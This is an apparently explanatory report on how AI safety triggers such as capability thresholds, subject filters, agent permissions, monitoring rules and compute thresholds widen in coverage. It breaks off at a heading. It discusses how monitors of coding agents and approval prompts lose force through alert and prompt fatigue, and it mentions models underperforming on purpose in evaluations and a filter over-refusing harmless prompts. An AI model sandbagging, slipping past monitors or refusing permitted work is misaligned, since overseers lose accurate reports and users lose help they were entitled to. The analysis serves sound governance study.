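# When narrow safety triggers cover almost every case: thresholds, filters, permissions and monitoring at AI companies

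## What it means for a narrow trigger to cover almost every case

Companies that build large AI models reserve their heaviest safeguards for particular situations, which they identify with triggers. A trigger is a rule that applies a safeguard or restriction whenever a stated condition holds. The condition might be a dangerous ability in a new model, a forbidden subject in a user's question, a risky command from an AI agent (a model that acts on a computer as well as writing text) or a suspicious entry in a log. People who write these rules mostly expect the condition to hold rarely, but some rules apply to most of the cases they are checked against, and so do some of the exceptions to them. That may be a mistake or a sensible precaution, and judging which requires first defining "most of the cases".

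### Four kinds of trigger

Capability thresholds come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies companies publish on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, nine of which use capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI (2026) added a second public framework in May to match that law and the European Union's code of practice, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

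A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans filters, access controls, continual attempts to break its own protections, and tighter security for models at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that reached such a threshold. The model, Astra, found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which calls for safeguards during development as well as before release.

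A subject filter works on single requests. It usually uses a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests, outputs or actions and blocks those it scores as risky. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's staff write rules for what is in scope, develop training data from those rules and train the classifier on that data. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers run on every user request, and a request on a listed subject, such as building malware or designing molecules, usually goes to a less capable model (a fallback) instead of being refused.

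Agent permissions govern actions. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce them to what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In manual mode, for example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before running "npm test", a command that runs a program's tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can approve once, refuse, or approve and not be asked again. The last choice creates an allow-rule, a standing permission for the agent to take a kind of action without asking.

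A monitoring rule flags records, usually of things that have already happened, for closer review. OpenAI monitored its own staff's coding agents this way for five months. The system covered tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of an agent's work. IT Brief Australia reports that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers.

### Condition, domain and consequence

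The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes thresholds as having an "if-then" structure. In its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the "if" is a dangerous capability and the "then" is a set of further assessments and safeguards. These are the trigger's condition and consequence. The if-then form leaves out the trigger's domain, the population of cases being counted, which matters just as much for coverage.

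| Kind of trigger | Condition | Natural domain | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model could significantly help people with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon | All models the company assesses | Filters, access controls, tighter security |
| Subject filter | The request falls under a listed subject | All user requests | Fallback to a less capable model |
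| Agent permission | The command is not harmless by default and no allow-rule matches it | All commands the agent tries to run | A pause until the user answers |
| Monitoring rule | The record scores at moderate severity or above | All internal coding trajectories | Human review |

A trigger's nominal scope is the set of cases that its text or its authors intend it to catch. For frontier safety frameworks that intention is narrow: the Forum writes that they typically focus on a "narrow subset of risks", those that are severe and irreversible. Coverage is the share of cases in a named domain D on which the trigger actually fires:

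coverage in D = P(trigger fires | case is in D)

The vertical bar means "given that". One estimates the value by dividing the number of cases in D on which the trigger fired by the total number of cases in D. The nominal scope can be read from the rule, but the coverage can be found only by counting. The two can differ widely without anybody noticing, because the people who write the rules often aren't the people who hold the logs.

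The expression has no value without D. An example with invented numbers shows how much the value depends on the choice of D. A company logs 10,000 sessions with its model, 300 of which concern biology. A filter fires on 285 of the biology sessions and on 115 of the others.

| Domain (invented numbers) | Cases | Filter fires on | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Biology sessions | 300 | 285 | 95% |
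| All other sessions | 9,700 | 115 | 1.2% |

A filter that triggers in few sessions overall can still block nearly every query in one subject, so a manager and a biologist can look at the same log and correctly describe it as a rare interruption and a ban on the subject, respectively. Claude Fable 5 showed this pattern at its release in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), a report for The Register, quoted the company's figure that the filter triggered in under five percent of sessions on average, while Anthropic later wrote that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

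The 4% is a weighted average of the other two rows (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.012), so it depends on who the customers are. At a hypothetical research institute where nine in ten sessions concern biology, the same filter, with the same wording and settings, would fire on about 86% of sessions.

The domain D needs a definition that does not refer to the trigger, such as the user's profession or a label from an independent reader. If the company identifies "biology sessions" by where its biology filter fired, coverage is 100% by construction. The alerts and the total also need to be counted in the same unit. Dividing OpenAI's 1,000 alerts by its tens of millions of trajectories gives a coverage below one in ten thousand, but the alerts are counted by conversation, so this figure is correct only if each conversation corresponds to exactly one trajectory.

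### How small rates add up

A rule can look rare on each action and still reach most sessions. Take a rule that fires on a fraction p of an agent's actions, and a session of n actions. The chance of no firing on one action is 1 − p. If the actions are independent, the chance of no firing on any of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The rule therefore fires at least once in this share of sessions:

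1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the share is 18% for sessions of 20 actions, 63% for sessions of 100, and 95% for sessions of 300. Reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p actions. The share therefore grows as agents take on longer jobs, even if the rule stays the same.

If twenty independent rules each fire on 1% of cases, at least one of them fires on about 18% of cases (1 − 0.99^20). A committee that approves the rules one at a time sees 1% each time and may never look at the total.

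Real products work this way. When Claude Code's agent chains several commands into one line, a rule that requires a prompt applies if any command matches it, so longer lines have more chances to trigger a prompt. Anthropic notes that the classifiers on the Fable models check memory, search results and files as well as the user's message. A single request can therefore give them many chances to fire.

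Independence means that a firing on one action does not change the chance of a firing on the next, and that one rule firing on a case does not change the chance that another rule fires on it. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. For example, a rule about viruses and a rule about toxins will often fire on the same question. If all twenty rules fired on exactly the same cases, they would together cover 1% of cases, and if no two ever fired on the same case, they would cover 20%. The 18% figure is therefore close to the maximum for twenty such rules.

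For actions within a session, the range is far wider. A rate of 1% over 100 actions means an average of one firing per session. Every session could have exactly one, or the firings could all occur in 1% of sessions, leaving the other 99% with none. Some bunching is likely, because a session spent changing a live server involves many risky commands and a session spent tidying documentation involves hardly any. If half of all sessions had a rate of 2% and the other half a rate of zero, the average would still be 1%, but 43% of sessions would have a firing, compared with the 63% given by the formula with a uniform rate. The formula can warn that a per-action rate may mislead, but finding the actual figure requires counting sessions.

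### Error, vagueness and severity

People who complain that a trigger "fires on everything" often don't distinguish between how many cases it covers, how often it is wrong, how loosely it is worded and how harsh its effects are. Each of these can vary separately.

A false positive is a harmless case on which the trigger fires, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. A false negative is a harmful case that the trigger misses, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses. If five of the 300 biology sessions in the invented log come from people planning harm, no other session does, and the filter fires on all five, the false-negative rate is zero. If the filter had missed one of the five, the rate would be 20%. The other 395 firings are false positives. The false-positive rate is 4% across all harmless sessions and 95% among harmless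 biology sessions.

Those percentages match the coverage figures almost exactly, and this is no accident. If h is the share of harmful cases in the domain, then

coverage = h × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − h) × false-positive rate

When h is close to zero, the first term is negligible and coverage is practically equal to the false-positive rate. Most traffic to a popular AI model is harmless, so for subject filters people can treat the two as one number. When h is large, the two can differ substantially. For a capability threshold, the "harmful cases" are models that have the dangerous ability. If every flagship model a company builds after a certain date has it, the threshold will cover all of them and be right each time. The false-positive rate is then undefined, because there are no harmless cases.

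Companies may also define false positives differently. Anthropic defines one as a firing on content outside the classifier's scope, and it includes dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or a weapon) in that scope. If an honest virologist's question triggers the classifier and goes to a weaker model, this definition counts the firing as correct, though it would be a false positive if the test were harm. A company that judges by scope could therefore report a very low false-positive rate even if its filter stopped nearly every harmless virology question.

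Vague wording is also distinct from broad coverage, since an exact rule can cover nearly everything. A threshold on the computing power used to train a model is a plain number, yet Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that it may inundate evaluators with large models whose capabilities are all benign, and miss smaller dangerous ones. A vague condition may rarely be met. The top severity level in OpenAI's monitoring is for things like "coherent scheming", a phrase that two careful readers could easily apply differently, and it fired on no real conversations in the five months. Vagueness makes coverage hard to predict, because the outcome depends on who applies the rule, but it doesn't consistently make coverage wider or narrower.

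The burden of a trigger is roughly its coverage multiplied by the severity of each firing, so reducing either one reduces the burden. A rule that writes one line to a log for every action has total coverage but no effect on the user, while a rule that closes accounts may fire once in a million sessions and seriously disrupt the user's week. A fallback makes each firing less severe without changing coverage.

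Two everyday devices make a fair test of these distinctions. Suppose a fire alarm hangs outside a kitchen and sounds every noon when someone makes toast. Its nominal scope is fires. Counted over days, its coverage is 100%, and every firing is a false positive. The condition is perfectly exact, a certain density of smoke in the sensor, and the consequence is severe: everyone has to leave the building. Now move the alarm to a house where a fire brigade trains, and let the instructors light a real fire each day. Coverage remains at 100% of days and the false positives are gone. (Counted over minutes, an alarm that rings for two minutes a day covers about 0.14% of them, which will not console anyone on the stairs.)

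A seat-belt rule covers practically every car journey because it was meant to. The rule doesn't try to pick out the journeys that will end badly, so the nearly all that end without a crash aren't sorting errors, though one could call them false positives. The rule is clearly worded and takes little effort to follow, and its coverage matches its nominal scope. Wide coverage is therefore not a sign of trouble by itself. Coverage far beyond nominal scope, as with the toast, does need an explanation, but there may be a good one, such as that the toast-maker lives above a fireworks shop.

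### When the exemption is what spreads

An exemption has the same three parts as a trigger, but when its condition holds, a safeguard does not apply. Anthropic's policy allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers. An allow-rule in a coding agent exempts commands from the approval prompt, and a small change in its wording can exempt many more. According to Anthropic, a rule for "git log" followed by anything allows only that one command, which displays a project's history. A rule for "git" followed by anything allows every command of git, the standard tool for managing versions of code, including ones that delete files or publish work.

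The right domain for measuring an exemption is the set of cases that the safeguard would otherwise have caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent runs 1,000 commands, that an approval rule catches 100 of them, and that the user's allow-rules exempt 90 of those 100. Counted over all commands, the exemption covers 9%, which sounds modest. Counted over the commands that would have needed approval, it covers 90%. In general, if a restriction has coverage r, and an exemption covers a share e of the restricted cases, then the safeguard operates on

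r × (1 − e)

of all cases, which comes to 1% in the example. Anyone who reads only the restriction will believe that the agent stops ten times as often as it does. And anyone who counts only the prompts will conclude that the approval rule was narrow to begin with.

When a restriction comes to cover almost everything, it produces false positives, and the people it blocks have good reason to complain. An exemption that spreads as far produces false negatives, which users don't notice because an exempt action looks to them just like one that never needed a safeguard. Companies will therefore probably hear about spreading restrictions much sooner than about spreading exemptions. The order in which a system applies its rules can limit the damage from a broad exemption. Claude Code applies prohibitions first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow-rules, so even the broadest allow-rule cannot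 override a prohibition.

### A trigger that always fires

What a trigger adds to a safeguard is sorting: it separates the cases that need the safeguard from the cases that do not. The more it covers, the less sorting it can do, and there is an exact limit. By Bayes' rule, learning that a trigger fired multiplies the probability of harm by

P(trigger fires | case is harmful) / P(trigger fires)

The top of this fraction cannot exceed 1, and the bottom is the coverage, so a firing can raise the probability of harm by a factor of at most 1/coverage. In the invented log, 5 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, or 0.05%. Among the 400 sessions on which the filter fired, the figure is 1.25%, which is 25 times as high and the maximum possible at 4% coverage. Among the 300 biology sessions, 5 are harmful, or 1.67%, and among the 285 of those on which the filter fired, the figure is 1.75%. A reviewer who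 already knows that a session is about biology therefore learns almost nothing from the firing, even though the filter fired on all five harmful sessions.

A trigger that fires on 95% of cases still provides some information when it doesn't fire, since the 15 biology sessions that passed were all harmless. At 100%, it gives the same output for every case in the domain, so it provides no information, and its condition could be deleted without changing what happens.

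A safeguard that covers almost every case may still protect people, because some safeguards work equally well however many cases they cover. A filter that sends every biology question to a weaker model denies the stronger model's help to the five people planning harm, as a perfect filter would, but it also denies that help to the other 295. Tight security around a model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it, is no weaker when a company applies it to every model.

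Safeguards that depend on human attention, by contrast, become less effective when they trigger on almost every case. People can read 1,000 alerts, but if OpenAI's moderate-severity rule fired on every trajectory, its reviewers would face tens of millions, with the few that mattered unsorted among the rest. Approval prompts have the same weakness, which the UT Austin slides call prompt fatigue. When machines do the second review, the loss is mostly money. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes an October 2024 plan in which a small, cheap model scans content quickly and a more advanced model reviews anything that looks suspicious. If the cheap model flagged everything, the advanced model would have to read everything, so the protection would be at least as good, but the savings that justified using two stages would disappear.

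Some frameworks provide for thresholds that no longer distinguish between models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but Google finds that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold so that the next alert is informative again. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define risk tiers for their models, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.

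## Fixed numbers in a growing field

Google can reset an alert threshold that fires too often by editing its own policy. Legislators find it harder to change a number written into a statute, and in AI they have picked numbers that the leading developers soon exceeded. Such a rule can widen in coverage without anyone misreading or stretching it, because the number stays fixed while developers train larger models. Eventually a rule meant for a few exceptional models applies to every leading one. This is the simplest kind of policy drift, a change over time in what a rule covers, whether or not its wording changes.

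### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

The number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations per parameter (a learned number in the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size and cost of AI models.

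Computation is not harmful in itself, so training compute can only be a proxy for what a model can do. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, defend the proxy on practical grounds. More compute has generally meant more capability. Developers can estimate how much they will use before training starts, but they can test a model's abilities only once it exists. Outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the computers, can potentially check the figure without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps the burden on the companies with the most money. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny.

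### Which lines are in force

The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Under *Article 51*, on the Future of Life Institute's site, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely through the EU market. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also lists a duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that the model will cross it. A provider can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark results, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

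These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Three weeks later the office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

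American rules have set the threshold ten times higher, but most are no longer enforced. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, placed requirements on models trained with more than the same amount of compute, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold and counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning.

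| Rule | Line | What crossing it brings | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 FLOP | Export controls | Abandoned May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Public reports on new models and reports of critical incidents; a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | In effect since January 2026 |

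The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends dozens of provisions of the EU's AI Act but leaves the 10^25 threshold unchanged, with no amendments to Articles 51 to 55. The European Commission describes the figure as "currently under review".

The Act's figure needs reviewing because it is an absolute number used to apply a relative standard. *Recital 111*, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever somebody builds a better model, so the figure could match it only for as long as 10^25 FLOP happened to mark the most advanced models.

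### How many models cross the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimated how quickly AI development would outgrow fixed compute thresholds. They began with the total compute the world will use for AI. One estimate put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while the historical record suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the slower figure three times the weight, which produces a median of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

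The paper next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of it, those in the next factor of ten used about 9%, and so on. The paper varied the largest model's share between 5% and 50%, filled each size band with randomly drawn models until its compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

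"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count" forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26 (both ranges are 90% intervals). Subtracting each year's median forecast from the next year's gives roughly how many models newly exceed a threshold in that next year.

| Median forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
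|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 FLOP at year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Newcomers above 10^25 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP at year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The last row counts the new models covered by a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The count stays nearly flat, though the 90% intervals are wide, running from 6 to 35 models a year. It is comparable with the yearly counts of new models above the fixed threshold, not with the totals, because 15 is a single year's count and 165 includes all earlier years. Over the four years, the relative threshold covers about 60 new models and the fixed threshold about 142.

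Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within the 90% interval. This supports the forecast less than a test on new data would, because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years being tested. The database includes only notable models, which biases the medians low. But the number of models with legal duties could be smaller than the count, since some models never reach the EU market and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose.

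Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025, which closely fits the forecast's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. But Epoch lists another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out, and it rates its compute estimate as high-precision for only nine of the 33. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from test scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Outsiders therefore can't say exactly how many models the trigger covers, even though the threshold is a plain number.

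Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, compared with GovAI's median of 24. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both forecasts extrapolate from the same database. Epoch's slow and fast scenarios for that date give about 10 and 80 models, a range that better reflects how uncertain the forecast was in 2025.

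### Nearly all of the frontier, few of all models

Suppose the compute of the largest training run grows g-fold each year and a fixed line starts out ten times below it. After t years the gap is 10 × g^t. It reaches a hundred when g^t = 10, which takes

t = 1 / log₁₀(g) years

In Epoch's median scenario, g is 4.6, which gives a year and a half. Growth may be slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip sales and training runs may grow at different rates, but if the largest runs grew at that pace, the answer would be two and a half years. An EU regulation can easily take longer than that to get from proposal to enforcement.

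The frontier moved away from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP faster than either rate implies. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the largest known model was Google's Gemini Ultra, trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. Fourteen months later, in February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 46 times the threshold.

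If "frontier" means within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the 10^25 FLOP threshold covered 36% of frontier models in 2023 (four of the eleven in Kumar and Manning's data). Since February 2025, when Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP, it has covered all of them, because any model within a factor of ten of a run that large must exceed 10^25. The threshold therefore no longer separates some frontier models from others.

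Over wider domains the same line still looks selective.

| Domain, around mid-2025 | Models | Above 10^25 FLOP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's whole database | over 3,700 | 33 | under 1% |
| Models likely above 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | 33 | about 10% |
| Models within a factor of ten of Grok-3 | all such models | all of them | 100% |

The middle row covers roughly the models that the law applies to, because the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.

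### The $10,000 cash report

Banking has a much older rule of this kind. In 1972 the US Treasury began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. The amount alone triggers a report, whether or not the bank suspects anything (banks report suspicious activity separately). The threshold was still $10,000 in 2025. Consumer prices had risen more than sevenfold by then, so $10,000 was worth about $1,300 in 1972 dollars, and a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been roughly $75,000. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received more than 20 million of them in fiscal year 2023.

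Inflation has lowered the real value of the bank reporting threshold to $1,300 in 1972 money, though nobody decided that transactions that small deserved a report. The change was slow, so banks had decades to automate the paperwork. Training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, so it goes through the same sevenfold change in about sixteen months.

In March 2025, FinCEN lowered the threshold for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border, ordering them to report cash transactions above $200. A regulator that can adjust a threshold may therefore make it cover even more transactions if the reports seem useful enough.

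### Capable models below the line

As more models exceed the fixed threshold, dangerous models also begin to appear below it, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute each year. If efficiency improved threefold a year (an assumed rate), an ability that first needed 10^26 FLOP would need less than 10^25 after about 2.1 years, by the earlier formula with g = 3. A developer could then build a model with that ability without crossing the EU's threshold.

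Epoch found possible examples of this when it checked its method for estimating compute. It estimated some models' compute from their test scores alone and compared the results with the known figures. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is under the threshold, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That gap is within the method's usual error. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times its actual compute, which is harder to attribute to noise, though its actual and estimated compute were both below the threshold.

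Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, lets more capable models fall below a compute threshold, because the small model gains abilities that were developed with the larger model's compute. Spending more compute when a model answers a question has the same effect. Erben and colleagues cite this use of compute, along with training on AI-generated data, as a reason the link between compute and capability has weakened. Epoch judges that OpenAI's small reasoning models, such as o4-mini, probably fall below 10^25 FLOP.

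The rule can therefore cover too many models and still miss some that it should catch. The recital aims to catch the most advanced models. By that standard, false positives increase as more models exceed the threshold without being among the most advanced, and false negatives increase as efficient models match the leading ones while staying below it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse.

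### Ways to move the line

Indexing would raise the threshold automatically each year, as many tax thresholds rise with prices. Tax authorities have an official price index, but nobody publishes an agreed figure for the growth of AI compute. At the two annual growth rates that Kumar and Manning averaged, 3.4 and 6.3 times, the threshold would be 39 or 250 times as high after three years. Whether the threshold should rise at all is also open to dispute. It should rise with the largest training runs if the law is meant to cover the leading models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to cover models that reach a fixed level of dangerous ability. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency, but does not specify whether they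 should rise or fall.

A relative threshold needs no index and fits the recital better. Erben and colleagues advise using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and GovAI's median of 14 to 16 new models a year falls within that range. A relative threshold would also let a small regulator plan its work. The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

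But a relative threshold can exempt a model that is still dangerous. A model that could help someone build a weapon when it was the largest in the world can still do so after a rival trains one twenty times larger. Regulators could keep existing models under the rules permanently, but a new model of the same size and ability would still be exempt. One company's unusually large training run can also exempt its competitors' models. If the threshold had been a tenth of Grok-3's compute, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, would have fallen below it by Epoch's central estimates. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. For weapons, the first view seems stronger, and companies' capability thresholds follow it.

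Lawmakers can also add a second test, either as an additional requirement or as an alternative. California requires a developer to publish a safety framework only if it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and has revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers could build something just as dangerous, and $500 million is also a fixed number in a growing industry. The EU uses its second test as an alternative. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold based on other criteria, including its capabilities and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, according to Mishcon de Reya. This can catch some models that the compute threshold misses, but it cannot make the rule narrower.

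Capability tests come closest to measuring what matters, but they are slow and expensive, and developers run them after they have paid for training. That is a reason to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. The EU's procedure for contesting a classification works somewhat like this, except that the provider has to make the case and officials have to judge each one.

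The remaining option is for the regulator to amend the threshold, which in the EU requires only a delegated act, a measure that the European Commission can adopt without reopening the whole law. The Commission has said it may use one so that the threshold "continues to single out the most advanced models". Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. But nine months later the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, although tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold in the months ahead. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the largest training run roughly triples in nine months.

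## When a limit counts as crossed because it cannot be ruled out

Capability thresholds can come to cover nearly every leading model because AI companies have increasingly treated inconclusive test results as crossings. Under this practice, called precautionary activation, a company applies a threshold's safeguards because it cannot show that the model is below the threshold. Compute thresholds cover more models each year for a different reason, which is that developers train past a fixed number. Larger models alone should not have this effect on a capability threshold, since a larger model that still can't help anyone build a weapon stays below it.

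An argument with three premises leads from there to near-total coverage:

1. A model gets the safeguards unless the company can rule out the dangerous ability.
2. The tests that once ruled it out no longer can, because leading models score near the top of them.
3. Each new frontier model is at least as capable as the one before.

Every new frontier model then gets the safeguards, even if none of them has the ability. This conclusion follows only as long as nobody builds a harder test. The evidence since 2025 is mixed for each premise.

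### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it had designed for models that reach its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Its earlier models had all run under ASL-2. Under ASL-2, the company trains a model to refuse dangerous weapons requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is designed for sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic added real-time classifiers and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice.

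Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 without having found that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to stay on ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. These results don't prove that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but they meant Anthropic could no longer rule it out. The company added that models take longer to assess as they get closer to the threshold.

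Anthropic made the decision partly before it had the evidence. After launching 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them working before it needed them, and it expected to have to debug them in use. It also kept the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not need the stronger protections.

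Anthropic later released Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 as well. Claude Sonnet 4, launched alongside Opus 4, had stayed at ASL-2, so the mid-sized Sonnet line moved to the stronger protections with its next version.

### How much doubt is enough

One can write a burden of proof as a probability. Let p be the chance, in the company's judgment, that a model has the dangerous ability. Safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary cost C, in blocked work, money and delay. Leaving out safeguards that were necessary costs L. Applying them is the better bet when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

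p > C / (C + L)

If L were, for illustration, 50 times C, the company should act at any probability above about 2%. A company that waited for proof might act only above 95%. Between those two figures, where most disputed models fall, whether the company acts depends on who has the burden of proof.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy also allowed Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed, and Anthropic cited that permission when it explained the Opus 4 launch. Together, the two clauses suggest that applying the higher standard was less voluntary than it sounded, since Anthropic had to do so unless it could determine that the model was far enough below the threshold.

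OpenAI's practice is similar, but it defines its thresholds by a model's abilities and presents precaution as a choice in its announcements. For its 2026 model GPT-6 Sol, however, the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended a lower rating once it had "sufficient evidence" that the model was below the threshold, so the burden of proof was again on showing that the model had not crossed it.

Taken literally, the requirement to rule out an ability would cover everything. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that tests give a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper one. A tester sees what the model did with particular prompts and tools, and somebody else may get more out of it later. The model may also underperform on purpose. All three wrote the critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit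 that expects superintelligent AI to end in disaster, but the point about lower bounds doesn't depend on that view. OpenAI accepts it: OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes evaluations as a lower bound and lists further prompting, training and longer runs as ways to elicit more. (A system card is the report a company publishes on a model's tests and safeguards.)

The companies use softer standards to avoid covering every model. Anthropic asked whether a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold, and OpenAI asks whether it has a "plausible chance" of reaching one. Neither company attaches a number to its phrase, so a reader who takes "plausible" to mean 2% would apply the safeguards to different models than one who takes it to mean 20%. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five company frameworks they reviewed provided for probabilities, and their criticism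 seems right on this point.

### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

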